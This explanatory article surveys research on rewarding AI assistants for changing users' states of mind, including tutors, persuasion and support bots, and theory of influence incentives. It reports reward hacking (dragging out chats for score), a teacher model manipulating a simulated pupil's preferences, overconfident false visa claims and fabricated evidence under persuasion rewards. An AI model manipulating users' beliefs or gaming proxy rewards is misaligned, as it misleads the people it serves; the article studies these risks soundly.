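# AI assistants rewarded for changing how users think: reflection, curiosity and action as training objectives

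## Rewarding a state of mind instead of a correct answer

Developers mostly judge AI assistants by whether their answers are correct, their code runs and users like their replies. Some developers instead want the user to reflect, become curious or take action, and they count the assistant a success when that happens. Common examples are study tutors, coaching apps and tools for thinking through big decisions.

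*Are you the customer, or the product?*, a short explainer from the AI safety nonprofit LawZero, describes a woman who has made money on the stock market three months in a row and asks an assistant whether to quit her job and day-trade full time. The first reply in the table is based on the one LawZero recommends. The others are invented, each for a different goal.

| Goal | Reply | What earns a high score |
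|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | "Three months is too short to tell skill from luck or a rising market. Compare your returns after tax and fees with an index fund, look at your worst losing stretch, and check whether your savings could replace your salary." | The statements are true, or her decision turns out to be sound |
| Reflection | "What draws you to this: the money, the trading itself, or getting away from your job? What would you tell a friend with the same record?" | She weighs more considerations and says more about her values |
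| Curiosity | "Professional traders have a test for whether a streak like yours is real, and the result surprises most people. Want to try it?" | She asks a follow-up question |
| Action | "You've thought about this long enough. Pick a date for handing in your notice and we'll draft the letter tonight." | She commits to a date |

Only the first score depends on what is true. The curiosity reply can prompt a follow-up question whether or not traders have such a test. The action reply succeeds if she resigns, and under a slightly different score it would have done just as well by persuading her to give up trading for good. The reflection reply looks safer because it asserts nothing, but one of its questions suggests to her that she is running away from something.

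Readers can't reliably infer an assistant's goal from the words of its reply, either. In LawZero's example, an assistant built to keep people talking asks, "what does your gut tell you about the risk?" A conscientious coach might ask the same question.

### Rewards and stand-ins

With an *accuracy objective*, the score depends on whether the assistant's answer, or the user's eventual decision, is correct. *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?* (2025) describes a simple scheme for mathematics in which the model receives a reward of 1 if a checker can find and verify a correct solution in its output. With a *cognitive-state objective*, the score depends on a state of the user, such as reflection, curiosity or the intention to act. A wrong answer then doesn't lower the score unless the developer adds a separate penalty for it.

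A *reward* is a number assigned to a response. A *policy* is how likely a model is to give each possible reply at any point in any conversation. *Reinforcement learning* (RL) uses rewards to change the policy. The model tries out replies, some procedure scores them, and the training software adjusts the model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Nobody has to explain to the model why a reply scored well. If cliffhangers draw more follow-up questions from would-be day traders than plain statements do, a model rewarded for follow-up questions will tend to learn to write cliffhangers.

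The follow-up question here is a *proxy*, a measurable sign that stands in for a state nobody can observe directly. *From Sycophancy to Sensemaking* (2026) gives an invented example of a proxy failing. A physics teacher asks an assistant for drills on Newton's third law and sets a target of 80% correct. The student reaches 85% and the teacher prepares to move him on, but in class he can't explain why the forces are equal and opposite, or apply the idea to swimming. The drills didn't measure the understanding the teacher wanted.

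Curiosity and reflection are at least as hard to observe as understanding, so objectives that reward them have to rely on proxies, and developers tend to use the ones that are easy to measure. LawZero points out that a user's reaction is easy to collect, while checking whether an answer was true or helped the person is slow and expensive. For that reason alone, a developer who set out to reward correct answers can end up rewarding pleasant ones.

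### Why designers hold back the answer

Part of the motivation for rewarding a state of mind is how people behave when an answer is always available. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments in which 3,132 participants could answer or decline to answer hard questions about small visual details in films. In the first experiment, people declined 36% of the time without AI and 6% of the time when they could consult it. In a later experiment, access to AI cut correct answers from 28% to 10% and raised average confidence from 29.6 to 75.9. Paying for right answers and fining wrong ones made people consult the AI less and answer more questions correctly, but they still declined far less often than people without AI.

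The researchers chose questions that their model nearly always got wrong, so the fall in accuracy doesn't indicate how much accuracy people lose in ordinary use. Someone who expects an AI to be right most of the time also has reasonable grounds to stop saying "I don't know". Still, it took strikingly little to change people's behaviour. In the last experiment, the advice appeared on the screen without participants asking for it, and when no money was at stake, the share of questions they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

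People also take AI advice on personal matters. In a British trial reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025), 75% of participants who had discussed a topic such as their health or career with GPT-4o for 20 minutes said they had followed its advice. But *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which few people accepted badly justified moral advice.

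Another worry is that people who use AI lose practice. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) had people solve fraction problems. Some had GPT-5 in a sidebar, which was removed without warning for the last three problems. In the first experiment, this group solved 57% of those three problems, compared with 74% for people who had worked alone throughout. A second experiment fixed a flaw in how the first had screened out weak participants, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%.

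The loss occurred mainly among the 61% of AI users who said they had used the assistant to get answers directly. They solved 65% of the final problems, while people who had asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, about the same as the group without AI. Participants chose how to use the assistant, so this comparison can't show that hints prevent the loss, although the groups had similar pretest scores. Still, designers of tutors that give hints would hope to see this pattern.

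Some questions have no correct answer. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, gives the example of choosing between becoming a physician and becoming a philosopher. Helping others and pursuing truth are different kinds of value, and it may be that neither career is better for a given person, yet the two aren't equal in a way that would justify a coin toss. Philosophers call such options "on a par". Existing reasons don't settle the choice, so the person has to commit, which on this view means creating a new reason, for instance by resolving to be someone who takes responsibility for other people's well-being. Villiger thinks an AI can help as a partner for reflection. A reason that first appeared in the AI's text can become the person's own if they recognise it as a reason and endorse it, rather than simply doing what ChatGPT recommends.

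Part of the would-be trader's question, whether three good months are evidence of skill, has a correct answer, and an assistant that only asked how she felt about it would serve her badly. The other part, whether she would prefer a riskier life working for herself, may not have one.

In *AI Should Challenge, Not Obey*, published in Communications of the ACM, Advait Sarkar of Microsoft Research responds to such concerns by proposing that AI act as a "provocateur" as well as an assistant, looking for weak arguments in the user's work and offering counterarguments. The paper opens with a history professor who asks the Bing chatbot how to evaluate the legacy of Thomas Jefferson. The chatbot replies that by general consensus Jefferson was a complex figure who championed democracy and owned slaves. The reply contains no errors, but it leaves out the questions a historian would ask next, such as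 who constructed this account, from which sources, and how other accounts differ.

Sarkar expects constant criticism to frustrate people and suggests going beyond chat, for example with argument maps. Sarkar also lists benchmark tasks for evaluating provocateurs as missing, and leaves open how many provocations to show and how often. Anyone training such a system has to quantify these things.

A similar idea appears in *Understanding, Protecting, and Augmenting Human Cognition with Generative AI* (Tankelevitch, Kittur and colleagues, 2025), which summarises a workshop of 56 researchers and designers. A common theme was tools that help people reason forward to a solution instead of backward from one the AI has already produced.

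In *Thinking Assistants*, Park, Subramonyam and Kulkarni (2023) built and tested an assistant that asks before it answers. They recruited 80 people, about 20 to a group, to consider whether professional success or work-life balance would matter more to them over the next five years. One group wrote in an empty text box. The other groups talked to a chatbot that only asked questions, one that only gave advice, or one that asked questions informed by professional consultants' knowledge. Raters who did not know which group each text came from counted the reasons and strategies in it, and people who were asked the informed questions gave the most.

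A count of reasons is also a proxy, since a person can produce five bad ones. Participants' own ratings of how deeply they had thought did not differ between groups, but this may reflect a problem with self-ratings more than a lack of effect from the chatbot. In *Reflection Before Action* (2025), people rated their unassisted reflections as deeper and broader than they scored on a coding scheme. Asking questions doesn't seem to help by itself, either. Participants with the questions-only chatbot complained that its questions were hard to answer and led nowhere. When Park and colleagues put a version online for aspiring researchers, about 65% of the ratings were positive, but one user wrote, "Why do you keep asking me questions?" when trying to find out whether a professor's research was a good fit.

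### Screens, instructions and training

An "AI that makes people reflect" can mean a screen layout, a written instruction or a trained model, and these put very different amounts of pressure on the user.

Sometimes the prompting is all in the interface, which makes the user wait or asks for their own view before it shows the AI's. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions, and *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) cites evidence that they reduce people's acceptance of wrong suggestions. Among the dozen AI systems in *Reflective Computing* (2026), those that slowed people down usually did so by imposing a pause. The model stays the same, and the designer who picks the pause may try a few versions but doesn't tune it further.

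A developer can also put the request in the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's first message. *Reflecti-Mate* (2026) includes one for people facing a big decision, which tells the model to ask a single short, neutral, non-leading question each turn and suggest no new perspectives. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes a ChatGPT setting whose instructions at launch included developing self-reflection and fostering curiosity. The model follows such instructions as well as its earlier training allows. Its success or failure with a particular student does not by itself change the model, so any adjustment comes from people rewriting the prompt.

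A badly chosen instruction can do damage even without any optimisation behind it. In the trial reported in *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026), a reflection agent's script required it to get a decision at each step. The agent followed the script, and its accumulated demands for decisions predicted how much doubt participants felt afterwards.

The tutor in *Beyond Direct Answering* (2026) is rewarded for raising the intellectual level of the exchange and for using phrasings that tend to precede follow-up questions from children, including rhetorical questions and "extreme-value language". It is penalised for giving the answer away. Unlike adding a fixed pause to a screen, training on a reward automatically tries far more variations than a designer would by hand, and it favours whatever scores well, including tricks that nobody foresaw. If exaggeration scores well, training can make the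 tutor exaggerate.

A product can cross these lines without looking different to the user. When OpenAI launched study mode, it announced a plan to train the behaviour directly into its main models once it had learned what worked best. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), Anthropic's description of the values and behaviour it intends for its Claude models, already plays "a crucial role" in their training, so a document's wording can shape the model itself as well as steer a conversation.

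An accuracy objective includes at least a crude check on false answers, because the assistant loses points when the scorer catches one. A score for reflection, curiosity or action has no such check, and the methods that raise it can also change users' beliefs. Park and colleagues designed their online chatbot around an effect that psychologists call "saying is believing", in which people who argue for an idea and tie it to their own experience come to find it more persuasive. The effect doesn't depend on whether the idea is good. If an assistant asks the would-be trader to describe what makes her good at trading, she may become more confident that she is good at it, even though the assistant has told her nothing false.

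Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026) imagines an always-available Socratic coach, but concedes that closely related tools constrain or manipulate people's choices. Those tools might ask many of the same questions as the coach. If an assistant is rewarded for producing a state of mind, what keeps the user's beliefs tied to the truth and to the user's own reasons?

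## How these rewards are written and measured

Several research groups have published the formulas they use to reward a state of mind, so anyone can check whether any term depends on what is true. Most score either the wording of a reply or the reaction of a simulated user. One scores how well people do on a test they take afterwards without help.

### Rewarding a tutor's wording

HeuristicEdu is the children's science tutor in *Beyond Direct Answering*. Its developers wanted it to lead a child to the idea through questions. They took children's questions from the logs of a question-and-answer service that children aged 8 to 12 use in 14 Chinese schools, and put them to ordinary language models. Every model revealed key scientific terms in more than 96% of its opening replies.

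They first trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, to imitate 797 example dialogues, about half of them reconstructed from real conversations and the rest synthetic. Then they applied reinforcement learning. The model wrote eight replies to each prompt, and the software made the replies that beat the group's average more likely. The full reward was:

reward = 0.4 × cognitive depth + 0.4 × curiosity engagement − 0.2 × directness

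*Cognitive depth* uses Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks thinking skills from 1 (remembering) to 6 (creating). A second language model assigns a level to the child's message and another to the tutor's reply, and the reward term is the difference divided by five. The score does not depend on what the child does next, so a tutor that asks a child to invent an experiment can score well even if the child has no idea where to begin. The tutor can gain less when the child already asks sophisticated questions.

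*Curiosity engagement* is a score from 0 to 1 that a scoring model assigns based on surface cues in the tutor's reply. These cues tended to come before follow-up questions in the logs: rhetorical questions, analogies, "extreme-value language" (presumably words like "biggest") and openings that invite a guess. *Directness* is the share of a question's listed key terms, such as "photosynthesis" for a question about plants, that the tutor uses before the child does.

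No term measures whether the reply is true. The table shows scores for three replies to "Why is the sky blue?" The first and third are invented, and the second is an example of the trained tutor's work from *Beyond Direct Answering*.

| Reply | Cognitive depth | Engagement | Directness | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Air scatters blue light more than red, because blue has a shorter wavelength. It's called Rayleigh scattering." | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.20 |
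| Asks whether the child has noticed that the sky looks different at sunset, what colour it is then, and why that might be | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.36 |
| "The sky is the biggest mirror in the universe, and it's copying the sea! Have you ever wondered why it turns red at sunset? What do you think the sea is doing then?" | 0.4 | 1 | 0 | 0.56 |

These figures are partly guesswork. The table rates the child's question and the direct answer at level 2 (understanding) and the other replies at level 4 (analysing), which gives those replies (4 − 2) / 5 = 0.4. The developers don't publish the engagement formula, so the table adds 0.25 for each of the four cues and assumes that the key terms are "wavelength" and "Rayleigh scattering". On those assumptions, the false reply scores highest. It would still do so without the directness penalty, because removing the penalty would only raise the true answer's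 score to 0.

This does not show that the real tutor tells children falsehoods. It started from a model that can very probably explain the physics correctly, and the training discourages large changes from that model's behavior. But the developers report no measure of its replies' accuracy, and nothing in the reward would correct an exaggeration that children found exciting.

The developers tested the tutor on 30 new questions with a simulated child. They counted a dialogue as a success if the child stated the right concept within four rounds and the tutor never used a listed term. With instructions alone, the model succeeded on 30.0% of the questions. The best trained version succeeded on 63.3%, and the share of dialogues in which the tutor used a listed term fell from 30.0% to 13.3%. Imitation training had already raised success to 50.0%, so the reinforcement learning that followed accounts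 for four of the ten additional successes.

The developers got that best version only by dropping the directness penalty, which punished the tutor for giving away key terms. With the penalty, the tutor gave away more key terms than without it (leakage was 23.3%), and success was only 43.3%, lower than after imitation alone. The developers think the penalty made the model avoid scientific vocabulary in general, including words it could have used as hints, and that it worked against the engagement term, which favours rich language. That may be right, but the lost hints would have to be words that aren't on the list of key terms, because the test fails any dialogue in which the tutor uses a listed term.

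Chance could also explain much of the difference between the two versions, which is six questions. In a separate search over nine sets of weights, every run with a penalty this large and an engagement weight this small did far worse than the main run, even though the main run's weights fall in the same range. Leakage fell although no term penalised it, because questions score well on both remaining terms and seldom contain the answer.

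Unlike the reward, the test includes a check on truth, because the child has to arrive at the right concept. But another language model played the child, and it could almost certainly have explained why the sky is blue before the lesson began.

### Rewarding what people can do

*Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) took its rewards from real people's answers. Participants read about a fictional person and chose the better of two sets of exercises for them. One such person, Daniel, is a 31-year-old cook who wants to lose weight and become more flexible, so a set that includes pilates suits him. The AI could stay silent, give only an explanation, give both a recommendation and an explanation, or show both only if the participant clicked a button. The researchers arranged for it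 to be wrong on a quarter or slightly more of the questions.

Here reinforcement learning doesn't write any text. It picks the kind of help, depending on which of 64 situations the participant is in. A situation combines the concept that decides the question (four possibilities, such as safety or the person's goal) with four yes-or-no facts: whether the AI is right this time, whether the participant has done well on this concept so far, whether they did well at the start, and whether they score high on *need for cognition*, a personality measure of how much someone likes effortful thinking. The reward has two parts:

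reward = (1 − λ) × correct now + λ × correct later

"Correct now" is 1 if the participant gets the current question right. "Correct later" is 1 if they get a later question on the same concept right without any AI. Setting λ to 0 produces a policy for accuracy, and setting it to 1 produces a policy for learning. The researchers trained both *offline*, meaning from records, in this case of 142 people who received kinds of help chosen more or less at random. They used software to estimate which kind led to the highest reward in each situation.

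The learning reward is meant to change the user's mind, but it still depends on the truth because an expert supplied the answer key. It leaves out the decision at hand. The resulting policy offered the same mix of help whether the AI was right or wrong. Explanations that came with bad advice stated true but irrelevant facts about exercise, so a participant could learn from one and still pick the wrong set for Daniel.

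In experiments with 316 and 964 people, the accuracy policy consistently beat the usual design, which always shows a recommendation with an explanation. In the first experiment, participants high in need for cognition got 75% of questions right with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI alone. Much of the improvement came from withholding the AI's advice when it was wrong. The policy could do this because the researchers had given it information about when the AI was wrong, which a deployed system could only estimate. They acknowledge this simplification.

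The learning policy had much less effect. In the first experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more with it than with the accuracy policy, but people high in need for cognition did not. The second experiment found no significant difference for either group. The learning policy did not measurably beat the usual design in either experiment. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that the learning signal was too weak and that none of the four kinds of help reliably teaches people. They had also cut the practice questions from 21 to 15 in the second experiment to make room for more test questions.

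In the second experiment, people low in need for cognition learned more from explanations alone than from explanations with recommendations, but they also made more mistakes by following the AI. This casts doubt on the hope that engaged users are harder to mislead. One possible reason is that they thought about a misleading explanation and found it plausible.

### Changing a simulated mind

Testing policies on real people is slow and can be unethical. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (2026) raises this concern about classrooms and clinics. Many developers therefore train against a *user simulator*, a model that plays the user.

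*Proactive Dialogue Policy Optimization via Cognitive-State Transition* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulator, Cog-Sim, that represents a user's mental state as a mood and a list of up to four beliefs, three desires and three intentions, each with a strength from 0 to 4. Cog-Sim first classifies each assistant message as an attempt to influence, a request for information or social talk. Only an attempt to influence can change the list. Cog-Sim then determines whether the user is weighing the evidence or relying on cues such as authority and popularity, and how far the claim is from the user's current view. A language model proposes changes, and fixed rules limit their size.

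Those limits reflect a theory of persuasion. If users weigh the evidence and find the claim acceptable, a belief can move by up to 1.0 and an intention by up to 0.8. If they rely on cues, a belief can move by only 0.3, but an intention can still move by 0.6. An assistant that trains against Cog-Sim can therefore learn to make someone intend to donate while hardly changing what they believe about the charity. A pure question can't change a belief in Cog-Sim, although the "saying is believing" effect suggests that it can in real people.

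The training method, CSTPO, has the assistant choose a strategy, such as a logical appeal, and then the words. The software saves the simulated mind at certain points and replays the conversation from there with other strategies and other wordings, to find out which choice made the difference. The reward arrives only at the end, from a judge model that reads the transcript but can't see the simulated beliefs. It depends on the task:

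- In emotional support, the judge rates emotional improvement and the feasibility of the user's plan from 0 to 4 each, and the reward is their sum divided by 8.
- In fundraising, the reward is 1 if the user makes a clear, voluntary pledge and doesn't withdraw it, and 0 otherwise.
- In bargaining, the reward is how far the price has moved from the seller's target towards the buyer's. If the seller wants $3,895, the buyer wants $2,726 and they settle on $3,000, the buyer's assistant earns 895 / 1,169, or about 0.77.

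After imitation training, Qwen3-14B scored 0.420 on fundraising. CSTPO raised this to 0.460, or four more valid pledges in 100 test conversations. The bargaining score rose from 0.440 to 0.491, and the emotional support score from 0.582 to 0.624. Nearly all of the gain in emotional support came from more feasible plans, while the rating for emotional improvement rose only from 2.29 to 2.31 out of 4. In fundraising, the share of messages that pushed directly for a donation rose from 26% to 34%.

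None of the three rewards includes a term for whether the assistant told the truth. Ma and colleagues acknowledge this and publish a conversation that shows the consequence. In it, a new graduate, angry with parents who want a doctor in the family, ends the chat excited about working abroad and planning to look up visas that night. The conversation earned the maximum score, although the assistant had assured the graduate, partly in capital letters, that as an American they qualified for a particular British visa. Ma and colleagues call the assistant's visa claims overconfident and note that the score reflects emotional and practical progress, not factual reliability. In a fundraising example, the judge recorded a pledge, which is not yet a donation, without checking what the assistant had said about the charity. Ma and colleagues do not claim that the system is ready for real users.

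In *EmoLLM*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) also reward emotional improvement, but their reward includes a judge model's score of each reply for factual and logical reliability, among other things. They trained Qwen3-8B on simulated conversations that included medical consultations, technical support and academic peer review. During training, the model also takes the user's role after each reply and predicts how the reply will change the user's needs, view of the situation and feelings. The judge rewards plausible predictions. At the end of the conversation, the assistant receives a reward equal to the user's predicted emotional state at that point minus the predicted state at the start.

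The results suggest that an emotional reward needn't make a model less accurate. On medical conversations, 87.5% of the original model's responses were factually correct, as checked by a language model. Training on worked examples of emotional reasoning lowered this to 76.1%, and reinforcement learning with the full reward then raised it to 91.9%. Accuracy on the other three kinds of conversation followed the same pattern. It's hard to say how much of the recovery came from the reward's factual term, since Zhang and colleagues did not test a version that lacked only that term.

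Adding a factual term also doesn't rule out false comfort. Suppose a frightened patient asks whether a lump is harmless, and the assistant says yes without grounds. That reply still scores better than an honest one whenever

emotion weight × extra improvement > reliability weight × points lost for the false claim

So the protection depends on the weights and on whether the judge notices the falsehood.

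### Curiosity about the user

*Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2025) rewards the model for finding out about the user, not for making the user curious. In one test of the method, called CURIO, a simulated pupil prefers to learn either from stories or from hands-on activities, and the teacher model isn't told which. Another model reads the conversation so far and estimates the probability of each preference. The teacher's reward is the increase in the probability of the pupil's true preference, so a question that raises it from 50% to 90% earns 0.4.

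A judge model compared this teacher with one that had no curiosity reward. It found this teacher better adapted to the pupil in 75% of comparisons but rated its conversations better overall in only 40%. A version that used the logarithm of the probability won 74% of comparisons on adaptation and 57.5% on the conversation overall.

Two other versions failed in ways that matter for rewards about users in general. In one, the teacher earned credit at every turn for how good the estimate was rather than how much it had improved. Once the estimate reached 90%, each further turn earned 0.4, so ten turns of pleasant chat earned 4.0, and the teacher learned to drag conversations out. When only the increase counts, the gains add up to the final estimate minus the first one, so extra turns that don't improve the estimate earn nothing.

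The other version rewarded certainty about the pupil, whether or not the estimate was correct. A teacher can become certain by making every pupil look the same, which Wan and colleagues call "controlling behavior". In a sample dialogue, the pupil says they love stories and games. The teacher replies that it prefers hands-on learning "too" and proposes experiments, and the pupil then agrees that they learn best by doing things. Against the teacher with no curiosity reward, this one won 96% of comparisons when the pupil preferred hands-on activities and 0.5% when the pupil preferred stories.

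The certainty reward was meant to make the teacher learn about the pupil, but the teacher increased it by changing what the pupil said. This is close to what theorists call an influence incentive. The better versions of the reward avoid this problem by comparing the teacher's estimate with the pupil's true preference, which the researchers knew because they had assigned it. Nobody has that label for a real pupil, so a developer might well fall back on something like certainty.

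### Four ways to measure a state of mind

Krzysztof Gajos, who worked with Buçinca on the exercise experiments, told Harvard's engineering school that "as respectable engineers, we can optimize for human happiness," but they would first have to measure it. Developers mostly choose among asking users, observing their behavior, having a model judge the conversation, and testing users later. An assistant can score well on any of these measures without producing the state the developer wanted.

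Asking people how their thinking has changed is easy, but their answers can be wrong. In the second exercise experiment, participants high in need for cognition felt they had learned more from the accuracy policy than from the learning policy, although tests showed no significant difference. Across all participants in that experiment, felt learning was unrelated to tested learning. In the first experiment, the two were positively correlated among people low in need for cognition, so self-reports can sometimes be informative. Perhaps people take getting answers right as a sign that they are learning. If so, an assistant rewarded for making users feel they had learned could earn that reward by helping them get more answers right, even if they learned no more.

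Behaviour is harder to fake and doesn't require anyone to fill in a form. Jaques, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Human-centric dialog training via offline reinforcement learning*, built rewards for a chatbot from cues in real conversations, including laughter, sentiment and similarity between the two sides' language. But each of these cues has more than one cause. People laugh at a chatbot's blunders as well as its jokes. A follow-up question can come from curiosity or from a confusing answer, and the would-be day trader might name a date for resigning just to end the conversation. Platforms that optimise for clicks and viewing time face the same ambiguity. HeuristicEdu's reward is even less direct evidence of how users think, since its tutor can earn full marks for a reply that no child ever answers.

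A judge model is the obvious choice for measuring something like reflection because it can assess the meaning of a whole conversation. But it has only the text to judge from, so text that looks like insight or commitment will score well. In the $3,000 bargain above, the judge recorded a deal even though the simulated seller had agreed only on condition that a later inspection went well.

Simulated users make this worse. Ma and colleagues used the same model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, to play the user and to judge the outcome, and Zhang and colleagues used gpt-5-mini for both during training. If a model wrongly predicts that a certain kind of sympathy cheers people up, the users it simulates will cheer up, and it will score that as a real improvement. Five human annotators in Ma and colleagues' study found the trained fundraiser more persuasive than three systems built on GPT-5.5, but they were reading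 transcripts and the fundraiser had not tried to persuade them.

A later test without the assistant is the hardest measure to pass without learning the skill, because the person has to answer alone. But a participant could still pass some of Buçinca and colleagues' questions by remembering that pilates is good for flexibility, without learning to weigh a person's goals against their preferences. The physics student who passed his drills on Newton's third law had the same problem. The tests also came soon after the help. Half of the participants finished the whole second experiment in about 14 minutes or less, so the scores are weak evidence of lasting skill.

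And a test needs an answer key, so it can't cover the part of the would-be trader's question that may have no correct answer.

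## Why the reward can favour changing beliefs

A developer can reward curiosity or action without meaning to change what anyone believes. The reward may favour changing beliefs all the same, if three premises hold:

1. The rewarded state depends partly on what the user believes.
2. The assistant can affect those beliefs.
3. Nothing in the reward charges the assistant for affecting them.

Suppose the would-be day trader will quit her job only if she thinks she has a talent for trading. An assistant rewarded when she quits then scores higher by convincing her that she is talented. More generally, if some change in a user's beliefs raises the score by more than any reply that leaves those beliefs unchanged, every best-scoring policy will change the user's beliefs. The new belief could be true or false, because its truth doesn't affect the score.

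The first premise is hard to avoid when the target is action, because people act on what they expect to happen. For reflection, whether it holds depends on the proxy. A developer who measures reflection by how long users wait before replying can raise the score by forcing a pause, which need not change any belief. The premise does not hold for HeuristicEdu, the children's science tutor, because its reward depends on the tutor's wording, not the child's reaction.

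In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025), the amount of detail in an AI's answer and the confidence of its phrasing influenced which position people took and how strongly they held it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) that a system with little power over people will probably have no incentive to change them, while one that can influence them easily often will. An assistant would find it much easier to persuade the trader that three good months reveal talent than that her account holds twice what her bank statement shows.

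The third premise fails when the developer adds a penalty, such as the factual score in EmoLLM's reward. But the penalty has to apply to the particular change in belief that increases the reward. A penalty for false statements, for example, doesn't discourage an answer that is true but one-sided.

Even when all three premises hold, a system may not act on the incentive. Carroll and colleagues list limited data, too little training and convergence on a mediocre strategy as possible reasons. Some systems do act on it, however. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), rewarding models only for shifting a listener's beliefs made them fabricate more evidence.

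### Drawing the incentive

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) show how to check the first two premises with a *causal influence diagram*. The diagram has a node for each relevant variable, including the system's decision and its reward, and an arrow from each cause to its effects.

In a diagram for the day trader, the decision is the assistant's reply, and the reward is 1 if she names a date for resigning. One arrow goes directly from the reply to the reward, because an offer to draft her resignation letter makes resigning easier whatever she believes. A second path goes from the reply to the reward through her belief that she is a skilled trader.

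The second route makes possible what Everitt and colleagues call an *instrumental control incentive* on her belief. Roughly, the assistant has this incentive if its reward would depend on how it affected her belief, even if all the other effects of its reply were held fixed. Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows this incentive for a variable if and only if a chain of arrows leads from the decision, through that variable, to the reward.

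The incentive can exist only if there is such a chain. Even then, it may be absent or tiny, because the diagram shows which things affect which but not by how much. The analyst also has to know where the arrows belong, which is debatable for a conversation. For example, the trader's belief in her talent and her wish to leave her job may not be separate variables.

Everitt and colleagues use the example of a recommender system that is rewarded for clicks and can get more of them by changing users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it instead for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions, so that changing opinions no longer increases its reward. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) uses a similar method to remove an agent's incentive to influence "delicate" variables. A recommender can still do its job after this change, because it can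 look for posts the user already likes. It's much less clear what an assistant could still do if its whole purpose is to make a hesitant person act. If the developer scored it on what that person would have done with their original beliefs, it could earn little reward for getting them to act.

### Compared with leaving the user alone

Anyone who claims that an assistant influenced a user has to say what they are comparing it with. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, use an *inactive policy* that always does nothing. They describe the user at each step by a *cognitive state*, which covers anything that affects how the user would rate the assistant's actions, including preferences, beliefs and emotions. They then define three terms:

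- The *natural reward evolution* is the probability of each possible sequence of cognitive states under the inactive policy.
- A policy *influences* the user if it makes those probabilities different.
- An objective creates an *influence incentive* if every policy that scores best on it influences the user.

In symbols, if θ₀, θ₁, … are the user's successive cognitive states, an influence incentive requires

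P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π\*) ≠ P(θ₀, θ₁, … | π_inactive)

for every best-scoring policy π\*. If nothing the assistant does can alter these probabilities, no objective creates the incentive.

The first term includes the word "reward" because how a person scores the assistant's actions depends on their cognitive state. Carroll and colleagues think it strange to call a mere change of belief a change in someone's reward function, but they note that current methods for learning what people want from their feedback don't distinguish between the two.

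This definition is broader than the one based on diagrams because it includes side effects. Even HeuristicEdu's reward creates an influence incentive in this sense if all the best-scoring replies contain exaggerations and children believe them. A reward for correctly teaching a child why the sky is blue also creates one, since the child would have learned less from silence. An influence incentive is therefore a reason to look closely at an objective, not a defect in itself.

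Doing nothing is also hard to define for a chatbot. Without the assistant, the trader might ask her sister, read a forum full of successful traders or forget the idea, and each would give a different baseline. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge the problem and argue that developers should be more cautious where the baseline is hardest to define.

Their main example concerns Bob, who doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. Showing him one scores −100 by his present standards, but it turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of Bob's ratings, each made by his standards at the time, will convert him if it has at least three steps. The same mathematics can describe an AI personal trainer that nudges a tired person into becoming an energetic one, which many people would approve of, so the numbers alone don't determine which influence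 is acceptable.

Carroll and colleagues go on to compare eight objectives, which differ mainly in which version of the user does the scoring.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | It often pays to turn users into people who give higher scores |
| Final reward | The user at the end | Earlier objections count for nothing |
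| Initial reward | The user at the start | It can lock in old views, and can still favour influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The user as they would have become without the assistant | It gives up on helping people improve on that course |
| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with a ban on influence | Often only doing nothing qualifies |
| Myopic reward | The user now, looking one step ahead | Influence that pays at once still scores well |
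| Privileged reward | One version of the user that the designer considers correct | The designer has to choose, and the result can still favour influence away from that version |
| ParetoUD | Every version the user could become, each of whom must find the assistant no worse than nothing | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

Initial reward has perhaps the most surprising weakness, because an assistant judged by the user's original preferences seems to have nothing to gain from changing the user. Carroll and colleagues give the example of Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life if he had it. An assistant that serves Derek's original preferences pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though he is now miserable.

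A developer who asks users at the end of a conversation whether it made them think is using something close to final reward. The score goes up if the conversation has lowered a user's standards for what counts as thinking. Carroll and colleagues see a similar problem in the usual practice of training chatbots on people's comparisons of finished replies, which can reward flattery or sounding authoritative.

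Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight objectives either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical, and they suspect that no objective is right in general. If so, designers would have to choose between having the assistant help only where every version of the user would agree and making contestable judgements about which influence is good. They take some comfort in people generally managing to help each other acceptably without a theory of how to do it.

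Changing the *planning horizon*, the number of steps over which a policy adds up its reward, doesn't solve the problem either. A longer horizon makes slow forms of influence possible and gives later gains time to make up for early losses. Converting Bob loses 100 points over one step, breaks even over two and gains 100 over three. Carroll and colleagues analyse real-time reward in a simple class of cases, where the user can change once and never change back. They prove that a long enough horizon always creates an influence incentive if the changed user yields a higher average reward in the long run.

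Short horizons can also cause problems. Clickbait increases reward immediately, and training that considers only one step ahead doesn't account for the later loss of trust. YouTube explored longer horizons partly for this reason, but a longer horizon could also make it worthwhile to encourage addictive use. Carroll and colleagues construct an artificial case in which influence increases reward when the number of steps is odd but not when it is even. Rewarding an assistant for the user's next message favours cliffhangers, while rewarding it for commitment at the end of a long conversation leaves room for gradual persuasion.

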